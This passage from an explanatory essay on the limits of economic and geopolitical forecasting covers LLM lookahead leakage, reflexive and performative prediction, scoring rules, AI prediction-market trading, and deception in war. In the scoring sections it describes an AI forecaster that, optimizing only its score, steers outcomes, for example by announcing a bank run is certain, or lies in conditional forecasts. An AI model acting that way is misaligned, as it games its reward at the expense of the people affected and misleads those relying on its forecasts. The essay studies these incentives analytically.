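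### Why the limits differ

Galbraith and Tkacz found that variables with long content horizons are mostly persistent, meaning that they stay above or below their average for a long time. A government deficit persists because most tax rates and spending programmes continue from one year to the next. Growth in output is much less persistent, so this quarter's figure is little help in forecasting growth a year from now. The same variable can have a long limit for forecasts of its level and a short one for forecasts of its direction. A forecaster who knows that interest rates are 5% can be fairly confident that they won't be 1% next month, but still have no idea whether they will go up or down.

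Late and inaccurate data reduce how far ahead the economy can be forecast. Forecasters who answer the Consensus Economics survey in the last month of a quarter don't yet know that quarter's economic growth. In Japan and the United Kingdom, Breitung and Knüppel's first test found no useful information even in forecasts of consumer spending for the current quarter. Statisticians also revise their first figures. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) cites an estimate that the average revision to American GDP growth is more than one percentage point at an annual rate, or about a quarter of a point per quarter. In the earlier example with 40% carry-over, random errors of that size in the latest growth figure would reduce the content one quarter ahead from 16% to about 13%.

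Government policy can make a variable easier or harder to predict. Japan announced large changes in its sales tax well in advance, and these changes feed directly into prices. Breitung and Knüppel left the affected periods out of their main results, but when they included them, Japanese inflation was predictable at least six quarters ahead. A central bank that aims for 2% inflation makes inflation harder to predict. If the bank sees inflation heading for 4%, it raises interest rates to prevent that. If it always succeeded, inflation would depart from 2% only in ways the bank had not foreseen, and outside forecasters with the same data would not foresee them either. Policy changes can also alter how people behave, so that past statistical patterns no longer hold, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

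Some shocks have causes that the models don't include. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) documents that surveys, institutions' projections and households' expectations all missed the 2021 surge in inflation. To predict that surge in 2019, even an economist who understood price-setting perfectly would have needed to foresee a pandemic and governments' response to it.

Population, at the other extreme, can be forecast decades ahead. Everyone who will be 65 or older in 2046 is at least 45 in 2026, so a demographer can count them today and needs to estimate only how many will die or migrate. The number of children under ten in 2046 is harder to forecast because none of them has been born yet, although many of their future parents have. The 1980 forecast mentioned earlier, of 6.35 billion people in 2000, was within about 4% of the true figure, partly because nearly 4.5 billion people were already alive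 in 1980. It overestimated the growth in population by roughly a tenth, which is still very good for a forecast 20 years ahead. Pension planners can therefore estimate decades ahead how many old people they will have to support, but not how fast the economy that pays for them will be growing.

### Can machine learning extend the limit?

A new forecasting method can reduce error at horizons where forecasts already have some content, or it can extend the content horizon, which is how far ahead forecasts remain useful. In *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices*, Brisson, Campbell and Galbraith (2003) forecast growth in output and investment with models that combine information from many economic series. They found gains at short horizons, but Galbraith and Tkacz report that such models tended not to lengthen the content horizon appreciably.

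Testing language models in the same way is difficult because their training data may already contain the answers. Text from 2025, for example, probably includes the inflation rate for 2022. Some researchers instruct the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) tested this approach with prompts that ordered models not to use later knowledge, and concluded that models including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 might use it anyway, which makes their accuracy on past data doubtful. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), removing names and other clues from the prompt does not fully solve the problem either. Using only events after a model's training ends does solve it, but leaves few forecasts to score.

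The safest method is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for six months in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, using four language models that could search the web. Every hour, the models estimated upcoming figures for 16 American indicators, including GDP, inflation and unemployment. The study compared these estimates with the consensus of economists on Bloomberg, a financial data service. Its main score measured how well a model's disagreements with that consensus predicted the stock market's reaction to each release. A model that always agreed with the consensus would score 0, and one that predicted the reaction perfectly would score 1.

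The best model, GPT-5, tied with the consensus of professional forecasters, so on balance its disagreements with them neither helped nor hurt. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests and found no sign that the models had copied their numbers from Bloomberg or the Federal Reserve. Matching professionals is a good result for a general-purpose model, and more capable models have come out since. But the forecasts began only in the last week of the month being forecast. For March inflation, for example, the models started at the end of March and stopped when the official figure came out on April 10. Because the month was nearly over when they started, the study can't show whether the models would be useful a year ahead.

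Carriero and colleagues tested longer horizons with MACROCAST, a small model that takes only numbers as input. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series, so it could not have memorised any real economic history. For each forecast date, they then trained it further on simulated data from standard economic models. They fitted those models only to the figures available on that date, so MACROCAST's training used no later outcomes or revisions.

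MACROCAST beat a simple model, which predicts each variable from its previous value, in roughly 80% of combinations of variable and horizon, and in 86% of cases one month ahead. These figures don't measure how large the improvements were, and they don't give a content horizon, because that requires a comparison with the long-run average. The difference matters less at long horizons for variables with little persistence, because the simple model's forecast is then almost the same as the average. Consistent wins in those cases would suggest that the limit had moved, provided they were too large to be luck.

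Other studies rely on weaker protection. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* trained its models on an expanding window of data, using only exchange rates from before each forecast. That works for models trained from scratch, but it can't remove what a pretrained model has already learned. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) instead looks for signs of memorization. One of its four tests compares GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 over a period covered only by GPT-4o's training data. Another builds an investment portfolio from the past currency returns the model has memorized, to separate memorization from prediction.

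*Who Saw It Coming?* tries to cancel out the effect of a language model's knowledge of what happened after 2021. It gives one model several personas, with the same data and instructions, and studies the differences between their inflation forecasts. Those differences are unaffected if the knowledge shifts every persona's forecast by the same amount, but some personas could prompt the model to use it more than others do. Even if the shift is equal, the method measures how the personas differ, not how accurate any of them would have been in 2021.

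Studies also differ on whether machines help most when the economy changes suddenly. Carriero and colleagues describe recent work in which Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model, had its biggest advantage over a standard statistical model in crises. But they note that this work did not rule out both kinds of leakage, from future outcomes and from revised data. A model would do especially well at forecasting a crisis that was already in its training data. *LGB+* (2026) compared several machine-learning methods with a survey of professional forecasters on American data. It found that the professionals had an advantage when a shift in policy changed how the economy behaved, because they could use judgement and current information that the statistical methods lacked. This evidence is also limited, because the paper's post-pandemic period includes only 13 quarters for GDP growth.

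None of these results establishes a longer content horizon for growth or inflation, and testing whether a language model has one will take years. If a model's training data end in mid-2026, its first two-year forecast cannot be checked until 2028. Even with 79 quarters of forecasts, almost 20 years' worth, Breitung and Knüppel could not reliably detect weak predictability. Researchers can avoid the years of waiting by using models that are quick to retrain for each past date. MACROCAST takes nine minutes to update, so testing it over four decades of data is practical.

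## Forecasts that change what they predict, and markets that absorb them

Reflexivity is the effect that a forecast, or any belief about the future, has on the outcome. For example, a central bank that forecasts inflation and then prevents it makes its own forecast wrong. Astronomers don't have to allow for reflexivity because, as the sociologist Robert Merton observed in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

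Twenty years before Merton, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory, argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never produce reliable forecasts. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarise his reasoning in *Performative Prediction*, any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong. Morgenstern thought this problem affected all predictions about society.

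Merton showed that a false belief can also make people act in ways that bring it about, which he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, the imaginary Last National Bank is sound until a rumour spreads in 1932 that it can't pay its depositors. They all rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank can pay everyone at once. He thought wars could start in the same way, when two countries believe that war is inevitable and each arms itself against the other. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true.

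Reflexivity also makes track records misleading. Someone whose rumour causes a bank to close can cite the closure as proof of foresight. An official whose warning prevents an epidemic appears to have raised a false alarm and gets a bad Brier score.

### When a correct public forecast exists

A forecaster could adjust a forecast to allow for people's expected reaction, but people would then react to the adjusted forecast, which would need another adjustment, and so on. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe this regress as the original reason for thinking that correct public forecasts of social events might be impossible.

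*The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) showed that a published price forecast can still be correct after people react to it. Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election polls in the same year. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome after people react to it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast is self-consistent if R(p) = p. At p = 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and at p = 1 it cannot be higher. If R is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, the gap between outcome and forecast can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so at least one forecast must be self-consistent.

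Suppose a city publishes a forecast every Monday of how many people its hospitals will admit with flu that week. Without a forecast there would be 1,000 admissions, but the higher the forecast, the more people stay at home, so admissions are 1,000 minus 0.6 times the forecast. If the city forecasts 1,000 admissions, there are only 400. If it forecasts 625, there are 1,000 − 375 = 625, and the forecast is right.

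The city can find this number without knowing the formula, by publishing each week's result as the next week's forecast. Each correction reverses the error and makes it 40% smaller. But this method fails if people react strongly enough. For example, if admissions are 1,000 minus 1.5 times the forecast, and cannot fall below zero, the self-consistent forecast is 400, but the city will not reach it this way.

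| Week | Forecast, with a reaction of 0.6 | Admissions | Forecast, with a reaction of 1.5 | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 760 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 760 | 544 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 544 | 674 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 621 | 627 | 0 | 1,000 |

With the stronger reaction, even a first forecast close to the answer drifts away from it, because each correction makes the error 50% larger. A first forecast of 410 leads to 385, then 423, then 366, and after eleven corrections the forecast is swinging between 0 and 1,000. A forecaster who knows the reaction can calculate the answer of 400 directly, but one who knows only roughly how strong it is can still make smaller corrections. If the city moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest result each week, the forecast goes from 1,000 to 500, 375, 406 and 398.

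### Knowing the reaction

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but finding it can take a lot of knowledge. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast. A correct forecast might therefore exist without anyone ever discovering it. Palacio-Vera also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension of their work, which used a model of farm prices. The price settled down with perfect public forecasts, under certain stability conditions, but never with imperfect ones.

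Election forecasters may not even know which candidate a published poll will help. It could help the leader, because people like to back a winner, or the trailing candidate, because the leader's supporters stop bothering to vote. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* reports that researchers still dispute which effect is normal, and that the answer may depend on the country and the type of election.

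People's belief in forecasts can also change. In the first flu example, officials who wanted as few admissions as possible would publish a forecast of 1,000, knowing it was false, because this reduces admissions to 400. After a few winters of exaggerated forecasts, people would probably stop paying attention, and the 0.6 would shrink.

Palacio-Vera is more optimistic about situations involving "hermits", his term for people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do. For example, some drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy. If a group contains enough hermits and everyone learns from past mistakes, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people will believe it.

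A more basic objection is that the 1954 proofs need continuous quantities, whereas people make discrete choices, such as whether to vote. The cosmologist John Barrow argued in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that the theorem behind Simon's proof cannot apply to choices. An earlier article, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), also claimed to refute Simon. The objection matters little in a large electorate, where some forecast will be right to within a few hundred votes if no small change in the forecast ever moves more votes than that. It matters much more when one person or government decides.

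In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in his model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. This is true even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### When no public forecast is correct

Suppose a government will try to prevent a war only if the published risk is at least 50%, and that its efforts would cut the true risk from 80% to 10%. If an agency publishes 80%, the government acts and the risk is 10%. If the agency publishes 10%, the government does nothing and the risk is 80%. Every forecast of 50% or more is at least 40 points too high, and every forecast below 50% is more than 30 points too low.

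No single published probability is correct here, and neither more data nor more intelligence can produce one that is. Even if the agency knows exactly how the government will respond and what the risk will be in each case, the best Brier score it can expect is 0.25. It gets that score by publishing 50%, as would someone who knows nothing about the country.

The problem comes from the government's sudden change in response at 50%. A correct forecast would exist again if the probability of action rose gradually. Suppose the government never acts on a forecast of 40%, always acts on one of 60%, and becomes steadily more likely to act in between. A forecast of 49% is then self-consistent, because the government acts with a probability of 44%, which brings the overall risk to 49%. But this forecast also has an expected score of 0.25, because the agency can't know what the government will decide.

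An agency that faces the same situation many times can still become well calibrated. If it publishes 49% in four cases out of seven and 50% in the other three, the government acts only in those three. On average, war then breaks out in half of all cases, which matches the forecasts of about 50%, although each forecast was wrong by 31 or 40 points. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), Perdomo (2025) uses calibration to analyse forecasts that influence outcomes, but the war example shows why calibration alone is a weak standard for them.

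### Secrecy and conditional forecasts

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which have no effect on events. If the agency tells nobody, the risk of war is 80% and a forecast of 80% is correct, but nobody uses it to prevent the war. Briefing the government in secret would not keep the forecast accurate, because the government's reaction changes the risk.

Keeping a forecast secret works better when the people who need it are not the people whose reaction changes the outcome. In the first flu example, the city could privately tell hospitals to expect 1,000 patients, and the hospitals would have the right number of beds. But there would be 375 more patients than if the city had published the correct public forecast.

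A conditional forecast avoids this trade-off. The agency can publish two numbers, an 80% risk of war if the government does nothing and a 10% risk if it acts. Both are correct whatever the government does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example about Covid-19 and social distancing, and cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts temperatures separately for different amounts of pollution.

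Boeken and his co-authors prove that this is guaranteed to work only if the condition captures the whole effect of the forecast on the outcome. Suppose the enemy also reads the agency's report and attacks early if it looks alarming. The risk then depends on the report as well as on what the government did, so the agency would have to specify the enemy's reaction too.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as advice. Suppose a government evacuates its embassies only when its spies have seen signs of an attack. Attacks will be more common after evacuations than at other times, although evacuating doesn't cause them. Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of problem fatal for conditional prediction markets, because no wording of the rules can make traders forecast the effect of a decision rather than what usually accompanies the decision.

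Even with a good conditional forecast, predicting whether there will be a war requires forecasting the government's decision, which may be the hardest part. Another option is to forecast only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who chose horizons too short for new public health measures to make much difference.

### Forecasts that select the outcome

Some situations have several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability of a run becomes

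f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so all three forecasts are self-consistent, but the 60% forecast is unstable. If the newspaper publishes 61%, the true probability is slightly higher, and repeated corrections raise the forecast to 90%, while corrections starting from 59% lower it to 10%. In practice, only the 10% and 90% forecasts can last, and which one the newspaper publishes determines whether the bank will probably survive.

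Even a forecaster who understood every depositor couldn't use that knowledge to choose between publishing 10% and 90%, because both would be correct and both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers". If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even when no correct private one does, because depositors have no shared expectation to act on until the newspaper publishes the forecast.

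*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extends these ideas to machine-learning models, which make a separate prediction about each person. In one example, a bank decides that a borrower is risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting at the normal rate and 20% at a high rate, and the bank charges the high rate whenever it forecasts at least 15%. Forecasts of 10% and 20% each lead the bank to charge the rate that makes the forecast correct. A bank that starts with 20% will charge the high rate, see 20% of such borrowers default, and conclude that its model is accurate.

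Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if people's reaction is weak enough and the penalty for errors has a suitable shape. In the flu example, the condition is that the reaction is weaker than 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them even when a better model exists. The bank would have to offer some risky borrowers the normal rate to learn that 10% is possible.

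### The Lucas critique

The Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976, concerns a related problem: people change their behaviour once they understand a new policy.

Suppose unemployment is 6% when inflation matches expectations, and falls by half a point for every point inflation exceeds them. People have expected 2% inflation for decades. An economist finds that unemployment was 5% in years with 4% inflation, and recommends 4% inflation every year. Unemployment falls to 5% at first, but once people expect 4% inflation, it returns to 6% while inflation stays at 4%.

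The data correctly described how people behaved under the old policy. A larger model trained on the same data would make the same mistake if it learned only that inflation and unemployment move in opposite directions. Lucas wanted economists to model people's goals and expectations, which should hold up better than statistical patterns when policy changes. An AI forecaster that understood how firms and workers form expectations could do better than one that extrapolated from the past, provided it was right about how quickly they learn.

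The 1954 proofs also influenced how economists model expectations. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that the proofs marked the start of a revolution in economic theory that some hoped would solve the problem of reflexivity. Its central idea, rational expectations, is that people's forecasts match the outcome the model produces when everyone acts on those forecasts. Economists who use this idea assume that everyone has already found the self-consistent forecast.

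### Scoring a forecaster that can influence events

The Brier score, for which lower is better, rewards honesty only if the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. Suppose, using the formula from a biased-coin example by Perdomo and colleagues with illustrative numbers, that an event has a 70% chance of happening if the forecast is 50%, and that the chance rises by one percentage point for every five added to the forecast. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 75%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.188. A forecaster who says 83% overstates the chance, which rises only to 77%, but can expect a better score of 0.183 because the higher forecast makes the event more predictable.

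A forecaster can get a good score by predicting events better as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by pushing events towards outcomes that are easier to predict, which they call steering. An observer cannot tell from the score alone which one the forecaster is doing.

The bank run shows how harmful steering could be. With the formula given earlier, a forecast of 100% gets the best expected Brier score. It makes the true chance of a run 94.6% and scores 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%. An AI optimizing only for its score would announce that the bank was certain to fail.

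Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem is general. Under every strictly proper scoring rule, some situations have exactly one self-consistent forecast, yet a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. These were simple mathematical models, so they do not show how often real forecasters face this incentive. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and proposes a class of rules that avoids it in his model.

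For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. But these rules penalize some errors vastly more than others. An expert might gain millions of dollars for being precise near 67% but only a few cents for being precise near 50%. For questions with three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest.

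Forecasters can sometimes improve their scores by lying in conditional forecasts, because only the forecast whose condition comes true is tested. Suppose a government will choose whichever of two policies has the lower forecast risk of war. The true risks are 50% under the first policy and 95% under the second. An honest forecaster leads the government to choose the first and can expect a Brier score of 0.25. A dishonest forecaster gives the true risk for the second policy but says the first carries a 99% risk. The government then chooses the second policy, which makes war very likely, and the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.05. The false forecast goes undetected because the first policy is never tried.

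Boeken and colleagues' remedy is to base part of the forecaster's reward on how well things turn out for the government. Other researchers have suggested that decision-makers occasionally choose at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. Few governments would choose a war policy at random, however.

For AI systems, Oesterheld and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of treating the outcome as fixed during training while the system improves its forecast, so that it gets no reward for steering the outcome. Training on past events, as Turtel and colleagues did, also gives no reward for steering, because forecasts cannot change those events. But people can still react to the system's forecasts. The more widely they trust an AI forecaster, the more its forecasts will affect events, and the more information it will need about its readers.

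### Why prices are hard to predict

A prediction market is also a public forecast, and traders can profit by correcting it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if every trader is small, the market price should end up close to a self-consistent forecast, because no single trader can gain much from steering. Large bets can create worse incentives. Astral Codex Ten mentions bettors who threatened journalists to make them cover up information that would have lost the bettors money, though such cases seem to be rare.

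In 1965, the economist Paul Samuelson proved that price changes should be unpredictable in a market whose prices reflect all available information. Suppose a contract pays $1 if two countries agree a ceasefire this year, and traders put the chance at 40%, so the contract costs 40 cents. Tomorrow's talks are equally likely to go well, raising the chance to 60%, or badly, lowering it to 20%. On average, tomorrow's price will be 40 cents, the same as today's. If traders could already tell that the talks would go well, they would buy today, and the price would rise to 60 cents before the talks began.

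Samuelson's proof is about price changes, so an efficient market can still predict events very well. A contract that pays a dollar if a safe incumbent wins may cost 97 cents. The election is then highly predictable, but nobody can expect to profit from predicting it. Samuelson warned that the theorem did not prove that real markets work well.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 why markets cannot be perfectly efficient if information costs money. If prices reflected all information, nobody would earn anything from research, so nobody would do any, and prices would miss what the research would have found. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough to pay the people who correct them. If a careful forecast costs $10,000, traders will ignore any error worth less than that. If an AI can produce the same forecast for $8, much smaller errors are worth correcting. Cheap AI research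 should make prices more accurate and leave less profit in each correction.

In the best-known measurement of shrinking profits, published in 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 patterns that academics had claimed could predict differences in stock returns. Compared with returns in the original studies, returns from trading on these patterns were on average 26% lower in the years between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

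The first drop gives an upper limit on how much of the original result was luck, since researchers publish the patterns that look best in their data. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the patterns and traded on them. The returns that remained after publication were higher among stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, which is consistent with Grossman and Stiglitz.

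### AI trading profits in 2026

In 2026, several companies said their AI forecasters were making money in markets. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Hürriyet Daily News identifies him as Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen. Hindustan Times reports a total of $1.94 million, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The paper also reports that FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a Kalshi portfolio that began at $100,000.

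These stories are weak evidence of skill, because people who lose money with an AI seldom tell a journalist. Summer multiplied his money about 55,000 times. In a market with fair prices and no fees, a gambler with no skill who kept risking everything would have up to a one in 55,000 chance of doing that. If a million people tried it, about 18 would succeed. A place near the top of Kalshi's all-time rankings is therefore less impressive than the same result from a trader picked in advance. A full list of his bets would help separate skill from luck, because hundreds of small gains would be much harder to explain by chance than a few enormous ones. A few lucky months could also plausibly produce FutureSearch's 6%.

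Skill is still a plausible explanation, and it would not have to be extraordinary. Suppose a trader keeps finding contracts that cost 50 cents but have a 60% chance of paying $1, and he bets a fifth of his money on each, one after another. His money will typically grow by about 2% per bet. At that rate, about 540 bets, or two to three a day for seven months, would multiply it by 55,000. This ignores fees and assumes that his bets never move the price, which becomes unrealistic as his stakes grow.

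Scott Alexander suggests that speed is a large part of the advantage. A person might spend hours finding and researching one mispriced market, then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Alexander asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by the same amount again. The founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy profits on Kalshi and people with similar AIs were now competing for the rest. Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems would soon dominate such markets, leaving ordinary traders little chance of profit. Both men sell AI forecasts, but that gives them little reason to exaggerate how quickly the profits run out.

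### Beating the market and predicting the world

A small improvement in accuracy can produce large profits. In the example of contracts that cost 50 cents and have a 60% chance of paying out, the trader expects to make 20% on every bet. If his buying raises the price to 60 cents, the market's expected Brier score improves only from 0.25 to 0.24. His profit came from other traders' error, (p − q)². Most of the uncertainty about the events, q(1 − q), remains after he has taken all the available profit.

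A trader can profit without predicting events further ahead than everyone else. If an AI reads an official election result one minute before other traders do, it can buy the winner's contracts at the old price and make a great deal of money, but the public learns the result only one minute sooner.

If every trader used the same excellent AI, none of them could profit by forecasting better than the others, but prices might still be far more accurate than before. Falling profits therefore don't show that AI forecasting has reached its limit, because profits would fall whether prices had become nearly perfect or all the AIs were making the same mistakes.

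If profits like Summer's came from skill, they suggest that prices on Kalshi contained errors that someone could correct with public information. Those markets were partly computation-limited, which counts against the idea that existing forecasts can't be improved. To find out how much they can be improved, researchers would have to check whether prices a month or a year before the outcome become more accurate as AI traders multiply, using questions that are comparable from year to year.

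## Hidden intentions and deliberate deception

In war and diplomacy, people often hide the most useful information on purpose. Some of what a forecaster wants to know may not exist yet. Traders, by contrast, can profit from public information that others have overlooked.

Suppose a government wants to know on June 1 whether the president of a neighbouring country will invade by September. She may have signed the order in May and kept it secret. She may not have made up her mind. Or she may have decided to invade only if the government's main ally keeps its troops at home, so the answer also depends on the ally.

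Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets, which somebody knows and hides, from mysteries, whose answers nobody knows yet. The political scientist Joseph Nye, who chaired the US National Intelligence Council in the early 1990s, gave the number of Soviet missiles as an example of a secret. His example of a mystery was whether Boris Yeltsin could control Russian inflation, which spies couldn't find out because Yeltsin himself didn't know.

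Better intelligence collection can uncover a secret, signed order to invade, through spies, intercepted calls or satellites. Analysts can sometimes infer the order by better reasoning, if the preparations have left public traces that nobody has put together. While the president is still undecided, a spy's report that her generals want to attack would improve the forecast, as would knowing her well, but some uncertainty will remain until she decides because there is no decision yet to discover.

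If a leader is waiting to see what an ally does before deciding, a spy can discover this, but a forecaster must still predict the ally's choice. That is hardest when the ally is also waiting to see what the leader does.

Even a stolen copy of an attack order does not reliably predict whether or when the attack will happen, because leaders change their minds. Hitler ordered the German army to attack Poland on August 26, 1939, called off the attack on the evening of August 25, and invaded on September 1.

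### What troop movements reveal

Suppose that in ten of every hundred crises in which a country threatens its neighbour, it will invade. The chance of invasion is then 10% before any other evidence arrives. Suppose also that a country that will invade always masses troops at the border, while one that is bluffing does so 30% of the time.

Troops will therefore appear in all ten of the real cases and in 27 of the 90 bluffs. An analyst who sees troops should raise the estimated chance of invasion from 10% to 10/37, or 27%. If bluffers always massed troops, the analyst would see them in all hundred crises, and the estimate should stay at 10%.

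Suppose the analyst's agency intercepts an order to attack, and such an intercept is 20 times more likely if the country intends to invade than if it does not. The odds of invasion rise from 10:27 to 200:27, a probability of 88%.

These clues differ greatly in how much they improve forecasts on average. Someone who always forecasts 10% can expect a Brier score of 0.090. Watching for troops improves the score only to 0.073. If the agency intercepts an order in 80% of real invasions and 4% of bluffs, using both clues improves it to 0.028.

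A bluffer who knows that the agency is listening can send false orders. If bluffers who mass troops did this 40% of the time, the agency would be twice as likely to intercept an order when the intent was real as when it was a bluff. An intercepted order would then raise the chance of real intent from 27% to only 43%. To be more certain, the analyst would need other evidence that is harder to fake.

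### Why governments cannot simply tell each other

Deception matters more because governments often lack good reasons to be honest. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why. He starts with the puzzle of why wars happen at all, since war harms both sides and there should be a peaceful settlement that both would prefer.

Suppose two countries are in a dispute over $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning the whole amount, war is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both. But if each is sure it will win, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both.

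Governments can disagree like this because they have private information, such as the quality of their weapons, their plans, or how much they are willing to suffer. Fearon argues that private information alone does not explain war, because governments could share it. They must also have a reason to hide or misrepresent it. A government that exaggerates its willingness to fight may get a better deal, and one that reveals its plans may lose the benefit of surprise.

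In July 1914, German leaders discounted a true warning from Russia because Russian leaders had good reason to give it even if they were bluffing. On July 18, the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg over Austria's plans to crush Serbia. Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German chancellor was also hiding how firmly he supported Austria, to avoid looking like the aggressor, so the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until July 29.

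Actions can be more convincing than words if their drawbacks would deter a bluffer. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who broke them. Such drawbacks would explain why only 30% of bluffers in the example mass troops. But a leader who has mobilised an army finds it harder to back down, so the actions that reveal most about intentions can also make war more likely.

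Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. But it could not correct Russia's mistake, because Russian leaders had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and proof that Japan could win might have revealed how it planned to do so.

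Fearon's other main explanation for war does not depend on secrets. A country may attack a growing rival because the rival cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its strength later. An observer might see that danger in public figures on the two countries' economies and armies. Fearon also accepts that leaders with the same facts may disagree about who would win, because wars are complicated. He leaves such disagreements out of his theory because perfectly rational leaders would not have them, but a forecaster with better judgement could gain from them.

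### Which crises become wars

In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues from Fearon's theory that the causes of war fall in the error term, the part of a statistical model that its variables don't explain. If both governments know that one has the stronger army, they can allow for this in a settlement. Facts that both can see should therefore affect the terms of the deal. War should break out because of something that at least one government could not see, and outside observers usually see even less than the governments do.

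Researchers can still identify countries that lack the means or motive to fight, and Gartzke thinks they may become good at predicting crises. But he expects them to do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars.

Gartzke illustrates this with another dispute over $100 in which each side has an even chance of winning a war. Fighting would cost country A $20. A does not know what fighting would cost country B, but any amount from nothing to $50 is equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. In his solution, A demands $75 and B accepts only if fighting would cost it at least $25, so half of these disputes end in war.

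That solution leaves out A's own costs. War is worth $30 to A, so if it demands $75, it can expect 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 30 = $52.50. If it demands $65 instead, B fights only when its costs are below $15, which is 30% of the time. A can then expect 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 30 = $54.50, the most it can get. If A knew that B's costs were no more than $25, its best demand would be $52.50 and the risk of war would be 10%.

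An observer who knows how uncertain A is can therefore forecast 30% in some crises and 10% in others, which is better than giving every crisis the same forecast. Gartzke agrees that pairs of countries that understand each other better should fight less often. But without knowing B's true costs, nobody can tell which of the 30% crises will end in war. The best expected Brier score for those crises is 0.21, only slightly better than always answering 50%.

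Gartzke's argument does not apply to an observer who knows things that the governments do not. A third country with spies in both capitals could know B's costs as well as A's demand. The argument also depends on leaders' beliefs being right on average. If a leader always overrates his own army, someone who has noticed this can predict his mistakes. Gartzke thinks outsiders will rarely have such advantages, but governments use spies to try to gain them.

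### When rational opponents cannot learn to predict each other

Foster and Young (2001) prove in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* that two opponents may never learn what to expect from each other, however long they interact, even if both are perfectly rational.

In one example, A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails once a day. If the pennies match, B buys A a treat, and if they differ, A buys B one. The treat depends on which sides the players choose. For instance, two heads earn A an ice cream and two tails earn A a milkshake. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

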